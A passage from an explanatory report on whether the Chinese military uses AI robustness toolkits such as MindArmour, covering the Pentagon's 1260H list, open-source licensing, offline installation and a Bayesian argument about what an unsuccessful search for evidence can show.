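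Alibaba has since won part of its case. On October 26, 2026, the judge ordered the US government to stop enforcing a rule that barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The order leaves Alibaba on the list.

A company's inclusion on the Pentagon's 1260H list doesn't show that the Chinese military used its toolkit, because the law doesn't require evidence about any particular product. *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that direct or indirect affiliation with certain government or military bodies can be enough. Companies can also qualify as contributors to military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian industry to strengthen its armed forces. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon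 accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*, writes that the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States.

The reasons in the notice do not include any software, contract or military customer for any of the four companies. The timing also rules out a close link between Tencent's listing and AI-Infra-Guard. The Pentagon announced the list that included Tencent on January 7, 2025, and AI-Infra-Guard was first released publicly that year, so it had been public for at most a week.

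A developer's absence from the list also doesn't show that the PLA doesn't use its tools. IBM could never appear there because it is an American company, but researchers at a Chinese military university recommended its library as one of the three most popular. The list restricts whom the Pentagon may buy from and has no bearing on which free software a PLA laboratory may download.

### What an empty record can show

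Even a complete search of public tenders would miss classified ones, and the CSET studies cover only unclassified documents. Military laboratories also have little reason to publish test reports, which would show an enemy which attacks had worked against a model. A tender may give bidders a pass mark in a restricted annex. The PLA publishes some requests in surprising detail to attract companies that have not worked with it before, but it can still keep its test results secret.

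Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba released their toolkits under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and change the code without paying, registering or telling the developer. Military use therefore need not involve a sale that would appear in a contract database, which removes another source of evidence. A military laboratory could adapt MindArmour for its own sensors and would have no duty to publish the result as long as it kept the software to itself.

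Download counts also do not identify users on closed networks. MindArmour's installation guide explains how to install the library offline if the user supplies the other packages it needs. One person could download everything once, carry it into a secure building on a disk and install it on a hundred computers, which would raise the public download count by at most one.

How much an unsuccessful search should change a reader's mind depends on how likely real use would be to leave a public trace. Let p be the probability, before the search, that some military office uses a toolkit to qualify models, and let q be the chance that the search would find evidence of this if it were true. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

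p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q).

If the starting estimate for real use is 30%, an invented figure, and real use would leave a findable trace 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the estimate to about 8%. If real use would leave such a trace 5% of the time, the estimate falls only to 29%.

The military's purchase of an expensive server with a named processor may be fairly likely to appear in public tenders, because the military has to find a seller. Its use of a free library on a closed network is probably very unlikely to appear there. A formal requirement that suppliers pass a MindArmour test would fall somewhere in between, since bidders would need to know about the test even if the public did not. Failing to find MindArmour in the tenders would therefore be better evidence against such a published requirement than against private use in a laboratory.
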